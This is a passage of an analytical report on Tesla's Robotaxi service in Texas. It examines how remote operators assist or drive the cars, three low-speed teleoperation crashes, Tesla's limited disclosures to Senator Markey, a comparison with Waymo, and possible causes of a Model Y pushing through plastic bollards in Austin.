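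Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state by late November, but riders had logged only 518. Some of the unlogged cars were probably waiting for service to start, since a mid-November video showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked in Dallas, where the public could not yet ride in them. The 269 Model Ys of late August may also have included cars that weren't yet in use, so we can't assume that McKanna had missed two-thirds of the working fleet.

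Later mileage figures suggest that the growth on the register reflected cars in use. Tesla's cars had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, unsupervised by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, an article on Tesla's third-quarter results. That means roughly 37,000 miles a day after 3 September, more than double the earlier rate, although Cybercabs drove some of them. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla's cars covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in October. Waymo's Austin fleet had more than 300 cars, so Tesla could hardly have done this with a few dozen.

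According to Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, which IT之家 cited, the cars drove more miles without a safety monitor in Austin than in any other city between 22 January and 18 October. Dallas was second, with 608,130 miles.

IT之家 also reported that Model Ys in Dallas had been running around the clock without a monitor in the driver's seat since 11 November. Tesla may only have extended the Dallas service's hours, or it may have kept monitors there for part of the day until November. If it kept monitors, it could have done the same in Austin in August, at hours when few of the tracker's users were riding.

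## How much do remote staff help the cars?

McKanna's count covers only who was inside the cars. Tesla also has staff in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, who can advise a car or drive it over a data link. It does not publish how often they do either. Most of what outsiders know comes from a letter Tesla sent to Senator Edward Markey in March 2026 and a handful of crash reports.

Remote help is common in the industry. All seven companies that answered Markey's questions have staff who help their vehicles remotely in some form, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Tesla is unusual because its staff may also drive the cars remotely.

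### What happens when a car cannot proceed

When a stuck car or its passenger sends a request for help, Tesla's internal software assigns the request from a queue to an operator, who logs in and receives video, audio and data from the car. If the request came from a passenger, the operator and passenger can talk.

If the car's software asks for help, the remote operator starts with the milder options. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, operators can give the car advice, a new path or a short nudge. They can also add a waypoint, choose a new destination, restart the car's systems, and lock or unlock the doors.

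If none of that works, the operator may drive the car directly. The software has to grant access first, and the system checks the connection quality and the condition of the car. Tesla's letter gives two different starting conditions, the 2 mph limit mentioned earlier in one answer and a complete standstill in another. Once the operator is driving, the 10 mph cap applies. Tesla allows this because a stuck car would otherwise have to wait for a Tesla employee or a first responder to move it.

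A remote operator who drives a car directly also has to watch for obstacles. Tesla's examples of safeguards for this kind of driving include limits on speed and acceleration, but not automatic braking for obstacles. The cars may have automatic braking anyway, but if they do, it has not prevented every collision.

### What Tesla told Markey, and what it left out

Tesla says its remote operators are its own employees, all in the United States, and must have held a US driving licence for at least three years. A shift usually includes 7.5 hours of active work, and nobody may work more than five days in a row. The Austin centre supports the Austin service, with the Palo Alto centre as backup. Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week.

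It was much less open about how the system performs. Markey had numbered the questions, and Tesla's reply skips several of them:

- how often remote staff help, and how often their input changes what the car does
- the average and worst delay on the link
- any crash or near miss to which remote staff contributed
- the internal rules, including how many cars each operator covers

Markey also asked how many operators work at each centre, but Tesla named only the cities. It said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Markey had asked about crashes too, and by the date of the letter Tesla's remote operators had already crashed two cars in Austin.

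NHTSA may know more than the public. It wrote to Tesla about the Austin service on 1 July 2025, and Tesla answered in meetings later that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, and NHTSA had no public version to release.

### Delay and the view through a camera

Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's commands take time to get back to the car. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

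Tesla gave no figures for the delay, so this estimate uses Waymo's. Its typical one-way delay from US centres is about 150 milliseconds, or 300 for the round trip. A car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time. If the operator takes another second to react, the car travels nearly six metres in total before it starts to brake. At 2 mph, it would travel just over one metre in the same time, which is a good argument for a low speed limit.

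Delays can also be much longer than average. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, told Markey's office that its usual one-way delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds but the worst case was 500. An operator steering around a barrier when the picture freezes for half a second is working from an old image and may not realise it.

A remote operator also has only camera images, whereas a driver in the car can lean over to look past the bonnet and can feel a tyre touch a kerb or the ground start to slope. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists this missing physical feel, along with delay and poor awareness of the surroundings, as reasons for caution about remote driving.

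### Three crashes with a remote driver

The first known crash happened in Austin in July 2025, within weeks of the launch. A Robotaxi had stopped on the right side of a street and would not go forward, so the safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported one minor injury that did not need hospital treatment. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was probably the monitor.

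The second was in January 2026, also in Austin. Tesla says in NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) that the monitor asked for help with navigation and a "teleoperator" took control of the stopped car. The operator drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front-left wing and tyre. Again there were no passengers.

Having an employee aboard did not prevent either crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, put the monitor behind the wheel both times. That would be surprising, since Austin monitors usually sat in the passenger seat, and Tesla's January report states only that a monitor was present. In both crashes, the monitor also called for help. With nobody from Tesla aboard, the software or a passenger would have to call.

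The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026 and became public in July. A Model Y had stopped at a dead end on a residential road. While remote staff were helping it out, it went onto a grassy slope. As the operator kept trying to recover it, the car hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. A driver in the car might also have missed the stump, but could have got out to look.

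Electrek saw a pattern in which the software gets stuck, a person takes over remotely and then crashes. It added that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision. Crash reports cover only collisions, so this doesn't show how many remote interventions went well.

The list has since grown. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted five crashes under remote driving in the reports available by late November. Three of them had happened since the first public rides without monitors on 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over.

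Those three crashes allow a very rough guess at how often operators drive. Motorhead put the driverless fleet's mileage at nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one such crash per 670,000 miles. If one remote drive in 100 ends in a crash, operators took over about once every 6,700 miles, or every 670 miles if it is one in 1,000. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real proportion, three crashes is a tiny sample, and some of them may have involved cars with monitors. Still, if direct driving were both extremely rare and very safe, there would probably have been no crashes to report. The estimate also leaves out advice, which operators are supposed to try first and so presumably give more often.

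The coded fields in the crash reports can mislead. In the January report, Tesla recorded the automated system as engaged and the type of driver or operator as "None". Only the written description, which Tesla kept confidential until the spring, shows that a person was driving. Anyone who relied on the coded fields would have blamed the software for a human mistake. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla coded the driver as remote, and Motorhead found that two of the five reports do not mark a remote operator.

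### What lies behind Engadget's remark about remote drivers

Engadget gave no source when it said in August that remote human drivers had been connected to some rides that looked unsupervised. The most likely source is its earlier article, *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*, which relayed Wired's account of the letter to Markey.

In that letter, Tesla disclosed only that it lets operators drive "in rare cases". It did not identify any ride on which this had happened, give a number, or describe passengers who thought the software was driving when a person was.

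The crash reports don't show how much remote staff help on rides that look unsupervised. Both Austin cars had a monitor aboard and no passengers. The Houston crash comes closer to such a ride, but Electrek does not mention a passenger there either.

So the August remark goes beyond the disclosures it was based on. Tesla permits remote driving and has done it on public streets, but there is no public evidence that people in a control room were secretly driving passengers around Austin.

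### How Waymo does it

Waymo gave Markey a fuller account, though it also withheld a lot. Its remote staff advise, and the software decides whether to follow a suggested path. In its letter, Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo wrote that most requests turn out not to need a human answer, because the software works out what to do while waiting.

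Waymo has one tool for moving a car. On a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff drive the car? | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Where they work | Austin and Palo Alto | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
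| Staff on duty at one time | Withheld | About 70 |
| Typical one-way delay | Withheld | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| How often staff help | Withheld | Withheld |

Waymo's remote staff could not have been continuously driving or watching each car. The company had more than 3,000 cars at the time and gave about 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per trip even if they never take a break. A headcount from Tesla would allow the same calculation and help test the theory that every Tesla has its own remote monitor.

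Remote staff who only advise a car can still cause it to make mistakes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office pointed to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote employee gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject bad suggestions, but it didn't reject this one. Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using staff in the Philippines who need only a local driving licence, a complaint that does not apply to Tesla.

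Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, as expected, since neither company lets its remote staff drive. This is good evidence that a large service can manage without remote driving, but it can't show how often bad advice from remote staff contributed to a crash.

### Does the fleet drive itself?

Many engineers would say that occasional help is normal and doesn't weaken the claim. Level 4 does not require a car to finish every trip, so one that stops safely and waits for advice can still qualify. Even Motorhead accepts that the remote-driving crashes don't disqualify Tesla from Level 4. The need for help can also change as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Those figures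 are shares, so the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Markey's office takes the opposite view. It argues that if staff often help, the cars still depend heavily on people, and that companies withholding the numbers are hiding how autonomous their cars are. It was especially worried about Tesla, whose remote operators can drive the cars. Waymo answers that the raw number of requests means little when the software resolves most of them alone. That is a fair objection to publishing only the requests, but it doesn't justify withholding how often a human answer changed what the car did.

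The evidence supports a limited version of Tesla's claim. Under Tesla's rules, a remote operator can't drive a passenger across Austin at normal traffic speeds, and the three crashes described above, at 2, 8 and 9 mph, are consistent with the 10 mph limit. The software was therefore almost certainly driving nearly all the miles in August. But without Tesla's figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fleet could have kept running that month with no remote staff. That question matters more as the fleet grows, because a few operators can look after 20 cars much more easily than 1,500.

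The same secrecy makes individual incidents hard to explain. Tesla's logs should show whether an operator was involved in the bollard crash, which the passenger's video cannot, as Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) noted.

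## What happened when the Robotaxi hit the bollards?

A Model Y Robotaxi with no Tesla employee aboard turned right at an Austin intersection and drove into a corner of the roadway that is closed to traffic. It stopped, then pushed through some flexible plastic posts and drove on. No one was injured. Almost everything the public knows about the crash comes from one passenger's video and from Reddit users who worked out where it happened.

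### The video and the missing date

A Reddit user called bladerskb posted the clip to r/SelfDrivingCars, a forum about automated driving, under the title "Tesla Robotaxi Rams through several Bollards and keeps going". The clip surfaced on Monday, 17 August 2026, according to Electrek, which covered it the next day. Electrek described bladerskb as one of a handful of people who regularly ride Tesla's driverless service in Texas and film it.

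The date of the ride is unknown. Tesla first carried the public without monitors on 22 January, so the crash could have happened at any time in the seven months before the post. It was probably recent, because people who film these rides have little reason to delay posting a clip like this one, but that is a guess.

The date of the crash would help identify which version of the driving software was running. It would also show whether the crash happened before or after 22 July, when Tesla called the programme's safety record "impeccable". Electrek's headline placed the crash weeks after that claim, but only the video's release is known to have come after it.

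In the clip, the driver's seat is empty and bladerskb is filming from the front passenger seat, where most of Tesla's Austin monitors used to sit. Anyone can therefore check that this ride had no monitor in front, which isn't possible for most of the 170 rides in McKanna's count.

It is less clear how many people were in the car. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* refers to "passengers", while the other reports mention only the person filming.

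### The corner and its posts

A curb extension moves the edge of a street corner outwards, so that drivers have to turn more tightly and pedestrians have less road to cross. Some cities build them in concrete, but it is cheaper to mark off part of the existing road and put up a line of posts. The Austin corner is the cheaper kind. Electrek described it as a triangular pocket with flexible plastic posts around it, and Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* reported that the posts were there to protect pedestrians.

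The surface inside the triangle is therefore still road, and from some angles it could look like a short right-turn lane. A driver has to treat the posts and paint as the edge of the road, even though there is no kerb.

Reddit users spotted a Texas Orthopedics clinic in the background of the clip and found the exact corner by looking up the clinic on Google Maps. They then checked the corner in Street View, Google's collection of dated photographs taken from the road, which often includes older pictures. The posts appear in one from February 2024.

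That picture shows that the posts were up by February 2024, but they may be older. Potter said they had been there since early 2024, which treats the date of the photograph as the date of installation. The Driven's *Not quite impeccable* cited Reddit users who put the posts' age at "at least 3 years", which would mean August 2023 or earlier. The photograph is consistent with that estimate, but The Driven did not explain how the users arrived at it.

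Either date means the crash can't be explained by a sudden change to the street, such as posts put up for roadworks or a weekend event. The posts had been standing for at least 16 months when Tesla gave its first Austin ride, and for about two and a half years when the video appeared.

None of the press reports named the two streets, and they relied on Reddit users for the location. Anyone with the clip and a browser can repeat the users' check.

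### From the turn to the thud

The Model Y was turning right at what Carscoops called a large intersection. It should have gone around the outside of the posts, but it turned too early and entered the closed triangle.

The car stopped there. Over the next several seconds it crept forward, stopped again and waited, and it may have backed up slightly in between. Then it drove slowly forward into the posts, hitting them with a thud that is audible in the clip. "It hit em, it hit em," the passenger says. The car kept going down the street.

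The reports give that same outline but differ on some details. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* and zecar's *Tesla Robotaxi drives into bollards in Austin* (2026) also described the car's movements.

| Report | Before the final push | Getting past the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Electrek | Stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward, sat "for a while" | Pushed through with a "thunk" |
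| TechRadar | Crept forward, backed up, crept forward | Drove right through with a thud |
| Potter | Stopped, inched forward, paused, crept again "instead of backing out" | Pushed through slowly, bending the posts |
| The Driven | Came to a standstill, then "pulsing the brakes" | Squeezed between two posts and hit them |
| zecar | Stood for several moments, braked repeatedly | Squeezed between two posts and hit them |
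| Carscoops | Sat for several seconds, "unable to reverse out" | Tried to pass between two posts and hit them |

The accounts disagree mainly over whether the car backed up. Electrek and TechRadar wrote that it did, but TechRadar took much of its article from Electrek and listed the movements in almost the same words, so this may be one observation. The other four accounts don't mention backward movement, and three of them describe what the car did instead of reversing out.

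Both versions could be accurate. The car may have rolled back a short way, but not far enough to leave the triangle the way it came in. It may also have only appeared to move backwards. The Driven describes it "pulsing the brakes", and a car that brakes repeatedly at very low speed rocks on its suspension, which can look like reversing in video filmed from inside the cabin.

The video shows that the car did not reverse out, but not whether something prevented it, so Carscoops overstated the evidence when it wrote that the car was unable to reverse. A Model Y has a reverse gear, and none of the reports mentions anything blocking the way back.

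The reports also differ on where the car was. zecar said it was turning "towards" a blocked section of road, which suggests that the posts stood between the car and the closed area. Electrek and Carscoops said it was already inside the closed area when it stopped. Their version is more likely, because it explains why both discussed reversing *out*. If so, the car pushed through the posts on its way back to the open road. How it got in is less certain. It may have fitted through a gap between posts, and some viewers who compared the clip with Street View thought it had also clipped a post on the way in.

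The car was probably moving at about walking pace. Nobody has published its speed, but articles with "rams" and "bulldozed" in their headlines also describe it as creeping, inching and squeezing. The number of bollards is also unclear. Three reports mention two, while bladerskb's title has "several".

The car's short wait makes it somewhat less likely that a remote operator was driving it directly. Potter described a few seconds of stopping and starting, and Carscoops described several seconds of sitting still. An operator could hardly have taken up a request, logged in and begun driving in that time, though approving a path the software has already proposed might be quicker. Direct remote driving is still possible, because the car might have asked for help before it stopped, or the clip might leave out part of the wait.

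### Did the car first drive along a hatched shoulder?

In the most popular comment under Electrek's article, which got 54 likes, a reader made a more serious claim after looking at the corner on Google Maps. The reader wrote that the car must have driven along a shoulder with diagonal hatching "for what looks like a quarter mile" to end up where it did. Drivers are supposed to keep off hatching of this kind.

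If the reader is right, the car drove outside the traffic lanes for a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) before it reached the bollards. At 30 mph, that would have taken half a minute, which is too long to be a brief mistake at one corner.

There isn't enough evidence to accept the reader's claim that the car approached on the shoulder. The reader inferred the route from a map. The six reports all begin with the turn, and none describes the car driving on a shoulder. The car could have reached the same place by staying in the normal lane for most of the approach and crossing the hatching only at the end. The reader also called the car a Cybercab when it was a Model Y, a small mistake that suggests a quick comment rather than a careful reconstruction. A longer version of the video or Tesla's logs could settle the question.

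### Damage and responses

Electrek wrote that no one was hurt or in danger, and no later report contradicts it. The posts helped, because they are designed to bend when a vehicle hits them. Potter reported that they bent and guessed that the only damage was scuffed plastic. That is plausible at this speed, but no one has published an inspection of the car. No one has published a photograph of the posts after the crash either, so it is unclear whether they sprang back up or the city had to replace any.

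Under Tesla's own rules, a Robotaxi should stop after a collision and wait for a Tesla representative to review it, but this car drove on. Perhaps its sensors didn't register a bump against soft plastic as a collision. Tesla may also set the threshold for detecting a collision high on purpose, so that its cars don't stop in traffic every time they brush a branch. Or someone at Tesla may have already been connected and let the car continue. The reports don't show which explanation is correct, or whether the car stopped later in the trip.

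They also don't mention whether the passenger tapped "Pull Over" or "Support" while the car was stuck. A call to Support might have alerted Tesla before the car reached the posts.

None of the six reports includes a statement from Tesla or the City of Austin, or mentions a police report or a repair. It is still unknown whether a remote operator played a part, which software version the car was running, or what its number plate was. The plate could have linked the ride to an entry in Robotaxi Tracker. Tesla's logs should contain most of the missing facts, including the time and the speed.

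### How serious was it?

The collision was very minor. The car was moving slowly, the posts were soft, and nobody was reported to be standing behind them. Drivers hit posts like these often enough that cities buy ones that bend. The Driven and zecar both covered the crash in Australia. If a human taxi driver had hit the posts, the passenger might have complained, but it would not have made the news there.

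Tesla's Robotaxis had hit fixed objects at low speed before. Electrek (2026), citing Tesla's crash filings, reported that in September 2025 a Model Y in Austin turned into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Another Robotaxi hit a chain in the same kind of turn in Dallas eight months later. Both crashes were about as minor as this one, and a chain gives way less easily than a plastic post. Tesla reported both to the federal regulator, but that doesn't settle whether it also had to report hitting the posts.

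Carscoops called the turn "illegal and dangerous", which is hard to reconcile with Electrek's view that nobody was in danger. Electrek's view is more accurate about what happened that day, but the location makes Carscoops's description reasonable too. The city closed that triangle to keep cars away from pedestrians, and a car that enters it removes that protection even if it doesn't touch a post. If a pedestrian had been waiting there, the early turn could have been much more dangerous than the slow push through the posts that followed.

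The driving error was therefore more serious than the damage. Tesla had been running the service in Austin for more than a year, yet the car entered an area that had been off limits for years, then left by driving into bollards it had already stopped for. Electrek harshly criticised the software's behaviour but accepted that the crash was not significant on its own.

The video is good evidence that the software could make this mistake at this corner, but one clip can't show how common such errors are. Similar errors may go unnoticed, because few people regularly film these rides, and a car that brushes a post with no passenger aboard may leave no public trace unless Tesla reports it. This turn could also be a rare failure among thousands of rides.

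## Why did the car drive through posts it had stopped for?

The best explanation is that the software seems to have mistaken the closed triangle for part of the road, turned into it, and then picked a bad way out. A complete failure to see the posts fits the video worst, because the car stopped several times before it hit them. A remote operator may also have approved the last move, but only Tesla can check that.

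It is hard to be more exact, partly because of how Tesla builds its software. In many self-driving cars, one program finds obstacles and another plans a route around them, but Tesla has merged these jobs.

### From camera images to steering

Tesla's driving software is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that programmers write. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has explained it in two conference talks. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes a single network that takes in raw camera video and other data and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Engineers call this design "end-to-end".

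The more common design is modular. One part finds objects and lane edges, another predicts how other road users will move, and a third plans a path. Tesla previously used this design too. Elluswamy said that it loses information between parts, such as the uncertainty in the first part's detections.

Driving also involves trade-offs that are hard to write as rules. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a large puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road. Crossing into the oncoming lane is usually wrong, but the road ahead is clear, and the network steers around the puddle. The network learned in training how to weigh a puddle against driving on the wrong side of the road, so nobody had to specify it.

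Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, plus the other inputs, comes to about two billion tokens, or small units of data. The network's output is roughly two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. The network has to learn which details in the video should affect those two outputs.

The network learns mostly from the driving of Tesla's customers. Teslarati reported that their cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which Tesla selects the most useful parts. Tesla also uses a simulator, a second network that generates the video the cameras would record after each command. Tesla needs the simulator because, as Elluswamy said, a network can match recorded driving very well and still drive badly. One common reason is that a small mistake takes the car somewhere human drivers rarely go, such as the inside of a closed curb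 extension, where the recordings offer few examples of what to do next.

The network can also estimate where the road boundaries are and which parts of the space around the car are filled, which is called occupancy. Teslarati described Tesla's occupancy networks in 2022, when the idea was newer. With these networks, the software doesn't have to identify an object to avoid it. For example, a sofa in the road counts as filled space even if the network hasn't learned to recognize sofas.

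By 2025, Elluswamy was describing these estimates as extra outputs, useful for training and for finding faults. The car no longer has to produce an explicit list of objects and lane edges before it steers. Its path results from one pair of commands after another, so there may be no separate plan for an engineer to inspect after a crash.

### What a prior map or lidar would have added

Tesla's software does use some map data. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) listed "maps and navigation" among the network's inputs. This is presumably an ordinary navigation map, which would be used to route the car right at this intersection but wouldn't show the plastic posts at the corner.

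A prior map could include the posts. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) mentions one type of map entry, a "hard road edge" between an object and the drivable surface. If Waymo had surveyed the Austin corner since February 2024, its map should have marked the triangle as closed. A Waymo car would then have known this before the corner came into view, even at night or behind a truck.

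Each Tesla has to work out the same layout for itself from its cameras in the few seconds before the turn. Tesla's training data may well have included video of the corner, since customers had been driving past the posts for years. But training adjusts how the network drives in general and doesn't give it a reliable record of each corner.

TechRadar therefore had good reason, at least for the turn, to blame the crash on mapping more than on sensors. An up-to-date prior map would probably have kept the car out of the triangle, but it would have helped less once the car was inside and had stopped for the posts.

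The navigation map may have contributed. If the corner had a right-turn lane before the city put up the posts, an old map could have made the triangle look like the correct route. Street View pictures taken before the posts went up would show whether such a lane existed, but only Tesla knows what map data the car had.

Lidar would have measured the distance to the posts directly, in daylight or darkness, but it would not have shown that the area behind them was closed or that they would bend. Electrek was right to keep this crash out of the long argument over Tesla's lack of lidar. The Next Web mentioned the missing maps and the missing lidar together, but judging by the video, the map would have mattered more.

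A reasonable argument for Tesla's approach is that cars that rely on what they sense can drive in places nobody has surveyed, while roadworks can make a detailed map wrong overnight. Elluswamy said Tesla's software drove on difficult Chinese roads before Tesla had trained it on any data from China. The argument is weakest for long-standing features like the Austin posts.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the clip shows | What would settle it |
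|---|---|---|---|
| The software did not see the posts | The car drives into them without stopping | Several stops first | The camera video and the network's occupancy estimates |
| The software misread the lane layout | An early turn into the triangle, then a stop where the posts block the way out | Both | The estimated road boundaries and the navigation route just before the turn |
| The software chose badly once stuck | Hesitation, then a move that a careful driver would reject | Both | The steering and acceleration commands, plus simulated reruns of the scene |
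| A remote operator approved or drove the move | A wait while someone connects, then slow movement | A short wait and slow movement | Tesla's record of remote sessions |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Misreading the layout would explain how the car got into the triangle, but we also need the third or fourth explanation to understand why it drove into the posts.

The remote-operator explanation has the opposite gap, because an operator who joined after the car stopped could be responsible for driving through the posts but not for the turn. If an operator did approve a path the software had proposed, both made a mistake.

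A federal crash report might not settle this, because its coded fields can fail to show that someone was driving remotely, as happened in NHTSA's data on the January 2026 crash. Investigators would need the session record, including when anyone connected and each command they sent.

### Did the car see the posts?

Electrek argued that it is "fairly clear" the car detected the posts, because it stopped for them several times. The Next Web wrote that the car had to identify a fixed obstacle on the spot and failed.

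Electrek's argument is stronger, though it isn't proof. Cars turning right also stop and creep forward to check for traffic or to let a pedestrian cross. The press reports mention neither, but they don't rule them out. Still, a car waiting for traffic would normally continue along a clear path once it had a gap. This one stopped and started in front of a row of posts and then hit them, so it had probably stopped for the posts.

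The Next Web's statement makes more sense if it refers to the turn. As the car entered the triangle, it may have missed the posts or failed to understand what they marked, then detected them when they were directly ahead. The Driven reported both that the car failed to recognise the row of posts and that it detected them and stopped. Both can be true if they describe different moments.

They are also compatible if "detect" and "identify" mean different things. An occupancy estimate could show that something was in the way but not that it was a row of posts closing off a corner. The car could then stop without treating the whole area as off limits.

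Electrek went too far when it concluded that "sensing wasn't the problem". If the software mistook a closed triangle for a turn lane, it misidentified what was in front of the car, even if it located every post correctly. In a modular system, engineers could check whether the failure was in the part that interprets the road or the part that plans the path. Tesla deliberately removed the boundary between those parts, so its engineers may not get a clear answer.

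The car may also have detected the posts and then lost track of them. A thin post takes up few pixels, and an object close to the bumper can drop out of a camera's view. The network's memory should help, but Elluswamy mentioned a 30-second history only as an example. If the posts kept disappearing from the occupancy estimate, the car might well stop, creep forward and stop again before driving on. Tesla could check this by running the recorded video through the same version of the software.

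Or the car may have misjudged the gap. Carscoops and The Driven both described it going between two posts and hitting them. The software may have detected both posts but overestimated the space between them by a few centimetres. In that case the software did not plan to hit the posts, and lidar might have helped after all.

Outsiders can partly test this idea. A Model Y is about 1.9 metres wide without its mirrors, and they should be able to estimate the gap between the posts from Street View. If the gap is much narrower than the car, a small measuring error can't explain the crash.

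### Why didn't it reverse?

Tesla's software can reverse when something blocks its way. In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy showed a clip of a customer's car in China that met another vehicle on a narrow mountain road and backed up a long way until there was room to pass. In another clip, an empty Tesla backed away from some geese and went around them.

A third example was even closer to the situation in Austin. The road ahead was blocked, and the model output a description of the scene in words, a conclusion that it could not go straight on, and a call for a different route. Elluswamy said driving around the cones might have been very bad. Tesla (2026) listed the talk for 3 June, about eleven weeks before the bollard video appeared.

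Tesla chose these clips, and Elluswamy acknowledged that he had shown many successes. They are good evidence that the software can handle a blocked road, but not that it does so every time. The crash may also have happened before the talk, on an older version of the software.

Reversing was probably harder in Austin than in those examples. The car had just turned off a large intersection, so backing out could have put it in the path of traffic coming from behind. The software may have chosen to go forward as the less dangerous option, much as it chose the oncoming lane over the puddle. If the posts were soft and nobody was standing near them, that choice wasn't absurd. But the car could also have stayed where it was and alerted Tesla's remote staff, whose job is to help in such cases.

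Lack of practice is another possible reason. Tesla's customers make right turns constantly, but almost none of them have to get out of a closed triangle afterwards. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about automated vehicle safety, similarly noted that problems often appear in unusual situations or while a system is recovering from a failure. The Waymo car in that crash hit a pole as it pulled over, and the post suggested that it might have driven straight down the same alley without trouble.

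Tesla's logs might not show why the software went forward. They should contain the commands, but those record only what the car did. Tesla can have the model output its reasoning in words, but Elluswamy said in 2025 that the car shouldn't need this reasoning to drive and can skip it to save time. So Tesla may have no stored reasoning from the seconds before the crash, and an explanation generated later could be wrong.

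The simulator would be more useful. Elluswamy showed Tesla using it to replay an old failure with newer software and to edit a recorded scene so that a neighbouring car cut in. Tesla could do the same with the Austin corner. It could move the posts further apart, replace the plastic posts with concrete ones, or remove any traffic behind the car to see whether the software then reversed.

### Can the software tell plastic from concrete?

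Electrek wrote that the car "can't tell plastic from concrete" and warned that it might do the same thing to a solid bollard. The video can't support the first claim, because all the posts in it were plastic. The software may have been unable to tell the difference, or it may equally have recognised the posts as flexible and pushed through them for that reason, and both would look the same from the passenger seat.

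The car's slow speed is only weak evidence of why it drove through the posts. A driver who expected to touch them would go slowly, but the software might also go slowly because it was uncertain about the way ahead.

A Robotaxi's crash into a metal chain in Austin in September 2025 is only a little more informative. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11687*, the car had waited in the centre turn lane and turned left once the oncoming lanes were clear. A thin chain is easy to miss, so the crash doesn't show that the software saw the chain and mistook its material.

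Waymo has had a case in which the software probably did get the consequences of a collision wrong. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's recall report listed four conditions that could together lead to such a crash:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard edge around it
- the software gave the pole a low "damage score"
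- the pole was in the car's intended path
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid

*The Waymo utility pole crash* explained this by saying that the car had correctly recognised the utility pole but had a setting somewhere that treated hitting one as acceptable, though the post admitted that it was speculating about the setting. Waymo's report confirms the low score but doesn't say whether the software had recognised the pole. The post also called changing the map a mere workaround, but Waymo took the map more seriously and updated it to meet its own specifications around poles.

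Waymo had corrected both the software and the map in all 672 affected cars by 6 June, 16 days after the crash.

If Tesla's software treated the posts as safe to push, it may have done something similar, and in this case its estimate would have been right. There is no public evidence that Tesla uses an explicit damage score. In an end-to-end network, such a score could exist only as a pattern spread through the whole network, which would be harder to find and correct than a single wrong setting. Tesla would probably have to retrain the network and then check that it didn't drive worse in other situations.

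Even if the software correctly predicted that the posts would bend, it shouldn't have driven through them, because they mark an area closed to cars. Electrek's concern about a work zone with people behind the posts is therefore reasonable even if the software can recognise concrete.

### Waymo's gates, chains and cones

Waymo's cars have lidar and prior maps but have still driven into barriers. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). The incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that the agency had described some of the things the cars hit as "clearly visible objects".

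A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven collisions with chains or gates that NHTSA had asked about and nine more that Waymo disclosed during the investigation. The 16 collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury.

Waymo attributed the crashes to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them. Although Waymo has to answer to a regulator and distinguishes detection from response, it did not say how many crashes belonged in each group, so the public can't tell which one failed in a given crash. The Austin video leaves much the same question open.

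Waymo released the new software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December, months before it filed the recall report, so no cars had to be brought in. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during that rollout. Waymo said the update made such collisions much less likely. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and the one over the utility pole.

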